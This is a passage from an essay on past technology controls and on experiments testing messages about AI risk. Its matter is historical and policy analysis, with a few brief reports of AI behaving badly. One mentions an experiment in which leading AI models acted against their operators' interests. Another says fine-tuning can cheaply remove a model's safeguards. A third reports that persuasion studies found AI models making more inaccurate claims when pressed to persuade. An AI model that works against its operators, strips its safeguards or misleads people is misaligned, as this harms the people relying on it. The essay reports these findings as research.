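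Later results come mainly from Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory:

| Study | War | Predicted cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original team, 1983 | US and Soviet Union | 10 to 25°C on average over land, for months |
| Original team, 1990 | US and Soviet Union | 10 to 20°C in summer over northern mid-latitude land |
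| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | US and Russia | 7 to 8°C averaged over the globe, for years |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25°C averaged over the globe, for years |
| Los Alamos laboratory, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Small, with no nuclear winter |
| Livermore laboratory, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More than Los Alamos found, but shorter than others had predicted |

The global averages look milder partly because they include the oceans, which cool slowly. A fall of 7 to 8°C would still exceed the cooling of the last ice age. The critics seem to have been right about the most extreme temperatures, but the first study may have underestimated how long the cold would last.

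The dispute over smaller wars is about how much smoke the fires would send to high altitudes. The Los Alamos scientists used the same scenario and climate model as an earlier team, but their simulated fire sent less smoke that high. Critics replied that this fire was unlike the mass fires that would follow an attack on a crowded city. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), a review ordered by Congress, found relatively large uncertainties in the fires, their smoke and how people would respond, and it did not settle the dispute. The review committee also advised researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and give less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

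The scientists lost some of their credibility by seeking publicity. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that the subject was notorious for lacking scientific integrity. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) reproduces both remarks. Both men were reacting to Sagan's political advocacy as well as to the early release. Sagan opposed the arms race, and his policy proposals gave opponents a reason to treat the climate model as part of his politics.

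But the publicity also led to congressional hearings, a national research programme and two Pentagon reports. Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and less to the mixing of science and politics. Sagan's team could easily have avoided some of the damage by waiting eight weeks and giving *Parade* the same range of temperatures as *Science*.

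### What The Day After did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983, between the *Parade* article and the scientific paper, ABC broadcast *The Day After*. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. About 100 million Americans watched it, more than two-fifths of the population. According to Daniel, Wolff and Smith, many people expected the film to cause psychological harm, and some issued warnings beforehand.

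National polls before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions on nuclear policy. The film may have had few people left to persuade, since more than 70 per cent of the public already supported a freeze. Its message was also ambiguous. A viewer horrified by the film could conclude either that the country needed fewer weapons or that it needed a stronger deterrent.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that the polls gave a misleading picture. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. As well as policy, they asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people believed that their own political action could help prevent it. Either answer may change without the other. For example, a person can worry more, or know more about fallout, and still see nothing useful to do.

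Steyaert (1985) expected fear to make viewers less willing to act, because the film showed a terrible danger without offering a way to remove it. The test involved only 63 students, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The film gave the freeze movement an enormous audience but did not stop its decline. Wittner writes that media coverage fell rapidly after 1983 and that the movement had dropped out of sight by the late 1980s. This history is a rough guide to whether the film led to lasting action, and it is not encouraging.

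### Recent experiments on nuclear information

Researchers can now test such messages by randomly choosing who sees them. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Half spent a minute looking at two graphics about nuclear winter. Everyone then read a fictional news story in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

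| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Did not see the graphics | Saw the graphics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |
| US Democrats | 24.6% | 15.8% | −8.8 points |
| British Conservatives | 33.3% | 22.3% | −11.0 points |

Ingram emphasises that support was a third lower among voters for the parties then in government. The effect across all respondents was much smaller, but Ingram calls it statistically significant in both countries. On these counts, though, chance would produce a gap as large as the American one about 8 per cent of the time, and one as large as the British one about 15 per cent. For the two countries combined the figure is about 2 per cent, so the graphics probably had a modest effect. In the American sample, all of the fall came from Democrats.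 Among everyone else, the number who supported a strike rose slightly, from 62 to 65.

The graphics also showed how many people the explosions would kill directly, so some of the effect may have come from those deaths rather than from the climate information. And participants answered right after seeing only one side of the argument, which rarely happens in politics.

In 2025, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether messages against using nuclear weapons still worked when paired with counterarguments. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that the counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The message that still reduced support for using nuclear weapons was a warning that an American strike could encourage other countries to use them against America or its allies. Legal and moral arguments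 had much smaller effects.

Other experiments suggest that policy views are harder to change than beliefs. Vranka (2024) gave people examples of wars that nuclear deterrence had failed to prevent, such as the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan. Participants became less confident in deterrence and less positive about nuclear weapons, but their preferences between deterrence and disarmament did not change significantly. But the War Prevention Initiative summarises two experiments in which vivid descriptions of a strike's effects lowered support for the strike. These results are compatible, since it is easier for people to refuse to support a particular attack than to give up a defence policy they have trusted for years.

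### Did the campaigns influence Reagan and Gorbachev?

Public opinion matters for arms control mainly if it influences the people who can sign agreements. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig argues in *The Day After* (2023) that the film and other events of that autumn led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

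The rest of the entry makes this less convincing. Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. Gizmodo points out that he wrote about the film again two days before the broadcast, planning to present it as an argument for continuing what his administration was doing. He had just been briefed on the plans for nuclear war, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September. The film, the briefing or the attack on the airliner could have made him more anxious to avoid a war.

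Reagan's language had begun to change by April 1982, when he said in a radio address, shortly after senators proposed a freeze resolution, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The freeze movement was already active then, but neither the film nor the nuclear winter study had been released. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled organising "a huge effort" against the movement because it threatened funding for new weapons and perhaps Reagan's re-election in 1984. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

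This is good evidence that the movement worried the White House and affected what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it brought about disarmament. In March 1983 Reagan had announced a missile defence plan, which offered voters another way to feel safe and took some momentum from the freeze campaign.

Nuclear winter's influence is harder to find. In a 1985 report, the Pentagon said that the theory only strengthened the case for existing policy. Reagan used the theory to justify missile defence, Soviet officials used it to demand American concessions, and Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, but Ingram writes of "strong evidence" that it influenced both leaders.

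The best support for Ingram's view comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985. In 1988 he told The Washington Post that his new approach to foreign policy had absorbed the conclusions of "the movements of physicians, scientists, and ecologists" and of antiwar groups. In a 2000 interview he said that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Wittner adds that Gorbachev often met leaders of the Western peace movement and followed their advice, such as when he unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests.

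We should give these remarks some weight, but Gorbachev had reasons to be generous. He gave the first interview shortly before Reagan visited Moscow, and the second long after leaving office, when a moral motive made him look better than a financial one. Military spending was crippling the Soviet economy, and he needed calmer relations with the West to reform it. In December 1984, US intelligence analysts wrote that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought about nuclear winter (The Black Vault, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*).

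The timing is also evidence that a change of leader was the main cause. The marches, the film and the nuclear winter study all came by the end of 1983, but the superpowers did not agree to scrap their medium-range missiles until 1987, after Gorbachev had replaced an older generation of leaders. The campaigns may still have given him arguments and a Western public ready to accept an agreement.

Of all these efforts, the fallout campaign has the clearest connection to a treaty. Its supporters could point to a harm that parents already feared and to measurements that other laboratories could repeat, much as American experts could check the MAUD report. They also asked for something that leaders could grant with little sacrifice, since the weapons laboratories could move their tests underground. Sagan's team, by contrast, relied on a calculation that no one could test without a nuclear war, and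 it asked governments to give up most of their weapons.

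## Experiments on evidence, stories and arguments about AI risk

The effects of the film *The Day After*, the marches and the nuclear winter study are hard to separate because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without one of them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different messages. Since 2021 researchers have run several experiments on AI policy or AI risk, and others on persuasion in general. The results are easy to misread because the experiments measured different outcomes. A message can catch people's attention without changing their beliefs, and people who change their beliefs may still not support a new law or do anything to bring it about.

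### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested messages on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to send each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

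They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did about equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

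These are relative increases, and the absolute differences may be small. For example, if 5 per cent of offices had responded to the control email, 6.4 per cent would have responded to the expert information and 6.7 per cent to the stories.

Opening a story or attending a webinar also doesn't show that someone's beliefs changed. An aide may open a story out of curiosity, and a legislator may attend a webinar to prepare a case against regulation. The experiment is good evidence that stories can get busy offices to pay attention to a technical subject, but we can't tell from it whether readers became more worried about AI or voted differently. None of the published examples concerns catastrophic misuse.

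The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI to defend. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States "appeared bipartisan", and they study how such issues become partisan. A story that interested both parties in 2021 might now get a different response from each.

Research on other subjects suggests that stories attract attention more reliably than they win support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug policy, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The recipients were politicians the researchers had already identified as champions of the subject, so they needed less persuading than most.

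By contrast, *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that stories could weaken state legislators' support for early childcare policies, possibly because a story about a single family leads legislators to look for the cause of the problem in that family. A campaigner who counted only clicks would not have noticed this loss of support.

### What AI researchers make of the arguments

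AI researchers may respond differently because they can judge some of the technical claims for themselves. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical arguments (cited in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

In a pilot that Gates and Collin Burns ran that year, 28 machine learning researchers rated introductory materials on AI safety. They scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked highest. Essays that were more philosophical, the kind that people already worried about AI tend to recommend, ranked near the bottom.

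The pilot can help someone choose what to send a sceptical engineer, but it can't show what would persuade one, because nobody measured whether participants' views of the risk changed. Steinhardt's series barely mentions the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals and makes no explicit claim about human extinction, so readers may have agreed with it more because there was less to accept. The items also differed in author, length and content as well as style, and any of these differences could explain the scores. One of the better-rated items was a talk by Gates, and participants probably knew that Gates was asking for the ratings.

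Field measured beliefs directly. The 111 respondents, mostly academic researchers, rated nine statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists). Each then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again:

- an account of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
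- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction, as a baseline

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

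Field thinks the experts held on to settled worldviews. The small sample may be a simpler explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so only a large difference would have stood out. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. The result is a reason to doubt that one short text will change an expert's mind, but it can't show which kind of text works best.

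The experts who knew more about AI safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some respondents worked on it professionally, so their concern may have come before their familiarity with the research.

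In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. Since most respondents already accept the subject as respectable, advocates who want expert support need to show how likely the danger is. That is harder to do with an essay than showing that the subject deserves attention.

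### Do comparisons with nuclear weapons persuade anyone?

Joy's passage is the closest of these to a test of historical comparison. It had no clear effect, but so few people read it that this is weak evidence either way. Hatz calls the comparison between AI and nuclear technology "particularly prevalent and influential", but that review is about what scholars have learned from the comparison, not whether it changes listeners' minds.

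In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in a poll that year, against about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Everyone in those surveys saw the comparison, so we can't tell whether it raised or lowered support. A pollster could test this cheaply by leaving out pandemics and nuclear war for half the sample.

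Kestin and Soares used the sentence in surveys before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for 13 minutes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys.

The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 40–60 per cent before the event to 60–80 per cent afterwards. Both estimates are for a scenario in which companies develop AI largely unimpeded.

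| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was far more worried than AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the figures overstate its effect.

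Even so, the pattern is plausible, since people who have heard an argument many times have less to learn from hearing it again. It should also make advocates slightly uncomfortable, because after an hour, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more, which had not been true beforehand. Confidence also rose most among those who knew less.

### Facts and stories in front of the public

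Much larger experiments have compared facts with stories, though on other subjects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. In the treatment groups, the model tried to change the person's opinion using a randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, imitating a good canvasser's sympathetic listening, or giving as many facts as it could.

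Telling a model to concentrate on information worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and the canvassing style did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the part of the study that tested whether the effect lasted, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month.

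But the extra claims were less often true. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. Falsehood itself did not seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

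People in these conversations were responding to what looked like evidence, and most could not have checked it in the roughly nine minutes a conversation lasted. The result therefore favors honest advocates less than it might seem to. Someone who keeps to accurate facts has fewer claims to use than an opponent who is careless about accuracy and can keep producing more.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, approached the question from the other direction by taking the facts away. They recruited American adults who believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI model argue against it:

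| What the model did | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Argued with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| Gave relevant facts, with instructions to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| Argued with facts after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Without facts, the model turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. The instruction removed logic and references to sources along with the facts, so we can't say which of the three mattered most. The study is still strong evidence that argument matters a great deal. It could not detect differences between groups smaller than about six or seven points, so it is weak evidence that friendliness or storytelling contributes nothing.

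The method that worked best in both studies is hardest to use when a danger has no precedent. An AI model can draw on plenty of evidence to rebut the claim that the moon landings were fake, while there is much less evidence about catastrophic misuse of AI. An advocate can cite laboratory trials, incident reports and the speed at which models improve, but nobody has data on an AI-assisted pandemic.

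Stories do better when the aim is to get people to act. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, told roughly 6,000 people about a new American climate law. The information alone raised their belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations. A short fictional film about campaigners for such a law raised it by 0.5, enough to give the average viewer a stronger belief than about 69 per cent of people who had not seen the film. The film also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19 per cent and the number of people looking up climate marches by 54 per cent. Information alone had no effect on either.

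The film showed people campaigning and getting results, whereas *The Day After* showed only a disaster. That difference may matter more than whether a film is fact or fiction, though no experiment has compared the two films directly.

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a University of Michigan study, participants worked with AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies, which was meant to make remote risks personal. In an experiment with 894 people on satellite cybersecurity, this changed policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading an expert's short story on the subject. In another experiment, with 1,007 people on science funding, the advantage was 0.16, and the advantage over writing about something unrelated was too small to distinguish from chance. The satellite result is more relevant to AI misuse, because few people have experienced either danger.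 But two topics are too few to show that unfamiliarity explains the difference in results.

Reviews that pool many experiments, mostly on health, fit this pattern. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues concluded that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. Traci Freling and colleagues found in 2020 that stories were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally involved, for instance because a threat was severe. Catastrophic AI misuse is also a severe threat, but warnings about it often don't give readers something they can do, whereas health messages usually end with an action such as getting vaccinated.

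Support for a policy is also easy to overstate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Someone who wants to keep chatbots away from children and someone who fears engineered viruses can both strongly agree, although they want different laws. Support for the nuclear freeze similarly included people who wanted different policies.

Sorting the results by audience and outcome shows where the gaps are:

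| Audience | Attention or liking | Belief | Support for a policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Technical texts by peers preferred (28 people) | No clear change after one reading (Field) | No test | No test |
| Legislators | Stories and expert information about equal (Schiff and Schiff) | No test | Stories sometimes backfired, on childcare | No test |
| Public | No test | Facts did best, on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Facts did best on British politics (Hackenburg and colleagues); personal stories helped on satellites | A story helped, on climate (Page and colleagues) |

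Most of the blank cells are for results a campaigner would want. For example, none of these experiments tested whether a message about AI misuse changed how an official voted.

### The same evidence from different people

An audience may reject good evidence because of who presents it. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave legislators in two US state legislatures expert information about a policy. There was no evidence that this changed the positions legislators took in public. The same expertise did have an influence when a member of the legislature's own staff provided it.

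Costello and colleagues found that their participants cared less about the source. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. When the researchers pooled their data with two earlier experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with low trust moved about 11 points more than a control group.

Participants in the online survey had little to lose by changing an answer, and the AI addressed each person's own reasons in detail. Legislators have to defend their votes, know that a client is paying the lobbyist, and have no time to find out what the lobbyist left out, so it makes sense for them to rely more on the source.

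Many of the most detailed warnings about AI misuse come from companies that sell AI, and few legislators can repeat the tests behind them. A company may have reasons to exaggerate what its product can do, or to favor rules that burden its competitors. The experiments suggest that a company's finding will be more persuasive if a government institute or a legislature's own staff examine it and present the result. This is a reason to give those bodies more staff and better access to models, whatever policy one favors.

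### The dispute over standards of evidence

People disagree about how much evidence governments should need before they act. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) presents an article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars, who want AI policy both to rest on scientific understanding and to help produce it. Under their proposals, companies would disclose more about how they reduce risks and would have outsiders test models before release. A "safe harbor" would protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

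Bommasani points out that different fields accept different types of evidence. Health officials may look for results from randomised trials, while economic officials act on forecasts. If only observed harm counted, governments could never prevent a first catastrophe. A standard for AI must therefore set how much weight to give laboratory tests, expert judgement and trends.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. Their best-known example is tobacco. By the early 1950s, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. American tobacco companies promised in 1954 to support research, and then maintained for decades that the link was unproven. A 1969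 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the sentence "Doubt is our product".

The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to be suspicious when a company demands more proof that its own product is dangerous, but the comparison is imperfect. Smokers were already dying, and doctors could count the deaths, so tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Nobody has yet caused mass death with AI, so a person can sincerely ask for better evidence that someone could. Some leading AI companies have also asked for regulation, which tobacco companies did not do in the 1950s.

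Whether someone wants evidence is easier to judge from their conduct than from their words. Someone who does should welcome outside testing, incident reports and protection for researchers. The tobacco comparison fits well if a company calls the danger unproven but opposes measures that would help to prove or disprove it.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani grants that people have used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance", and Casper and colleagues say that regulation should first make it easier to identify and study risks. They differ mainly in which mistake worries them more, and so in what they think governments should do before the evidence is available.

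A simple calculation helps here. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without a new rule, *r* the share of that chance the rule would remove, *L* the loss from the catastrophe and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs $100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent. If it costs $20 billion, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. Compulsory incident reporting can therefore be justified by much weaker evidence than a long halt to AI development would need.

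People disagree most about *p*, and estimates for unprecedented events are unreliable, so the calculation doesn't settle the argument. Rules can also do harm that is hard to measure, such as holding back useful medical research. But the calculation does show why it is unhelpful to ask whether there is "enough evidence to regulate AI" without saying which regulation. It also matters whether a government can undo the rule, as it did with the recombinant DNA guidelines.

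### More research or more advocacy?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that we already know enough to act. The author says that between 100 and 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists largely determine AI policy, and that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. The author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this type of advocacy, and acknowledges having a stake in the matter.

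The essay's best example is screening DNA orders, which experts have long recommended but American law still doesn't require. Another study would probably add little. According to figures the essay cites, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Research is missing on other questions, such as how much current models help novices in a laboratory and how to check what a data centre computes without exposing its secrets. Even officials fully convinced of the danger would need both answers. One commenter on the essay doubted that known practices would be enough. The author replied that we would find out by applying them, which is fair for measures that produce data, such as incident reporting.

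Some of the essay's numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Its author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model look for the idea instead of the word, and it found 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or similar concerns. The author replied that only about ten described a threat to humanity's existence. The same search found "cyber" in 518 submissions and biological risk in 32, so attention to different forms of misuse also seems very uneven. But word counts don't show how many of the organisations privately worry about something they left out.

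The essay's central assumption is that conversations would convince officials, but the experiments only partly support it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI model changed opinions by 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a short message from it. Newcomers at the Harvard talk also changed their views considerably. But Field's experts hardly changed theirs, and the author cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

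If so, hiring more advocates may help less than the essay suggests, because legislators may discount them as they discounted the lobbyists. In the author's meetings after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, officials asked whether it was "just hype" and remained suspicious of the company. They wanted someone they trusted to tell them that the trend was real. This is the recollection of someone with a stake in the issue, but it fits the experiments on sources.

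Advocacy can also backfire. The essay discusses an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that raising awareness without a concrete proposal can encourage people to race, for instance by founding new AI companies. The physicists' warnings about a German bomb also encouraged a race. The essay responds that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing Europe's existing rules. Such requests reduce the danger, but an official who believes AI will be immensely powerful may still decide that their country has to build it first.

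Research and advocacy also can't be fully separated. In every presentation to officials, the author describes the same experiment, in which leading AI models acted against their operators' interests, and calls it the best demonstration available. Without that research, the advocacy would have less evidence to draw on. The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show much about whether an extra researcher or an extra advocate would achieve more, because that depends on whether a particular policy lacks evidence or supporters.

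More research on which arguments convince officials would also be useful. The work on lobbying suggests how to do it. Researchers could choose legislative offices at random to receive a briefing on DNA screening, have a staff member brief some and an advocate brief others, and then compare how many legislators in each group sponsor or vote for a bill.

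## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI fails

The table below compares the eight historical episodes on five questions. Its entries are rough because most episodes involved several controls with different results.

| Episode | What the control covered | Who had to agree | Could anyone check? | What persuaded the people who decided | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–45 | Knowledge | Physicists and journal editors | In print, but not in private | The war, more than Szilard's arguments | In the journals, mostly; against spies, no |
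| Nuclear materials, from 1946 | Materials and makers | Rival governments | At declared sites | A shared interest in keeping others from the bomb | The Baruch Plan failed; nine countries now have the bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Conduct | Biologists, most with one funder | Through publication | Respected colleagues and fear of outside rules | Yes, for a seven-month pause |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | Conduct | Governments | No | In the US, advice that the weapons added little | The Soviet Union broke it for about twenty years |
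| Chemical and DNA supplies, from the 1990s | Materials and users | Governments and suppliers | At declared chemical plants; hardly at all for DNA | In Japan, the subway attack | Declared chemical stocks are gone; most DNA companies failed a test |
| Bird flu and mirror life, from 2011 | Knowledge, then conduct | Journals, then funders | For funded work | Laboratory accidents and expert warnings | Redaction failed; funding rules kept changing |
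| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Knowledge and exported products | Researchers and companies | For products, but not for copies | Intelligence needs at first; lost sales and lawsuits later | Against companies, for a time; against individuals, no |
| Nuclear tests and the freeze, 1958–87 | Conduct | US and Soviet leaders | In the atmosphere, but not reliably underground | Fallout, protest and the missile crisis | The 1963 test ban did; the freeze never happened |

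### Patterns and their exceptions

Controls on scarce materials have generally lasted longer than controls on knowledge. A bomb-maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but academics rediscovered the British government's secret work on public-key cryptography within a few years. The strongest counterexample also comes from cryptography, where IBM and the NSA kept a method of attacking ciphers secret for about sixteen years. Few people knew the method, and they worked for organisations that were used to keeping secrets.

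Governments and scientists mostly agreed to give up things they didn't much want. Nixon renounced weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless, the superpowers could move their nuclear tests underground, and nobody had made a mirror bacterium. South Africa fits this pattern less well because it dismantled six finished bombs, though it did so as the Cold War ended, when they were probably worth less to it than they had been ten years earlier.

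Agreements also held up better when cheating was likely to be detected. Biologists who broke their moratorium would have had to hide their results, while Soviet weapons scientists already worked in secret. Iraq weakens this pattern, because inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site and still missed the weapons programme; inspections help only if they cover the places where cheating would happen.

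Events seem to have moved decision-makers more than arguments did. The fall of France, the Cuban missile crisis, the Tokyo attack and the laboratory accidents of 2014 each came shortly before a new control. The recombinant DNA pause is an exception, because biologists stopped work without an accident, a victim or much data. Unusually, the people who understood the risk were also the people who had to stop.

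Finally, most controls delayed the spread of a technology. Fission secrecy and the limits on exporting encryption both did this, but neither stopped it. The nuclear case is the main reason not to be fatalistic, since most countries still have no nuclear weapons after eighty years, and a delay that long is close to prevention.

### Five differences between AI and earlier technologies

A country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across a border, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with an AI model, which anyone can copy once its developer has released it openly. The paper adds that fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The main lesson of nuclear inspections therefore no longer applies after an open release,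 because there is no stock of material left to count.

But developers can still test a model before they release it and guard it against theft, and suppliers can refuse to sell the physical things an attacker needs. HLTH's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Call for Synthetic DNA Screening Regulations* (2026) reports that leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft AI joined a call in June 2026 for Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. Klyman and Piliero go too far when they infer that even closed models offer governments little assurance. A company that hosts its own model also controls any fine-tuning, so it can refuse a dangerous request if it recognises it.

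Companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) thinks this difference in political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project. Tooze reports a colleague's remark that winding down that project would not have crashed the stock market.

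Private ownership of AI makes wartime secrecy harder to repeat, because a government can't classify work it doesn't own as easily as it classified the bomb. It also makes a purely voluntary pause less likely. However, private organisations do comply when someone with power over them sets conditions. NIH attached conditions to its grants, and chemical companies admit international inspectors because national laws require it. The Outer Space Treaty, one of Klyman and Piliero's preferred models, holds governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

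AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal to put the dangerous part of a technology under international ownership fails for AI because nobody can separate that part from the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, is still a useful model because a similar rule could cover a technology with thousands of uses, although someone would have to judge what each user intends.

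Klyman and Piliero distinguish too sharply between peaceful and military nuclear technology. They say that reprocessing used fuel for its plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to make fuel for power stations. Inspectors have always had to deal with plants that could serve either purpose. AI poses the same problem on a much larger scale because it has so many uses.

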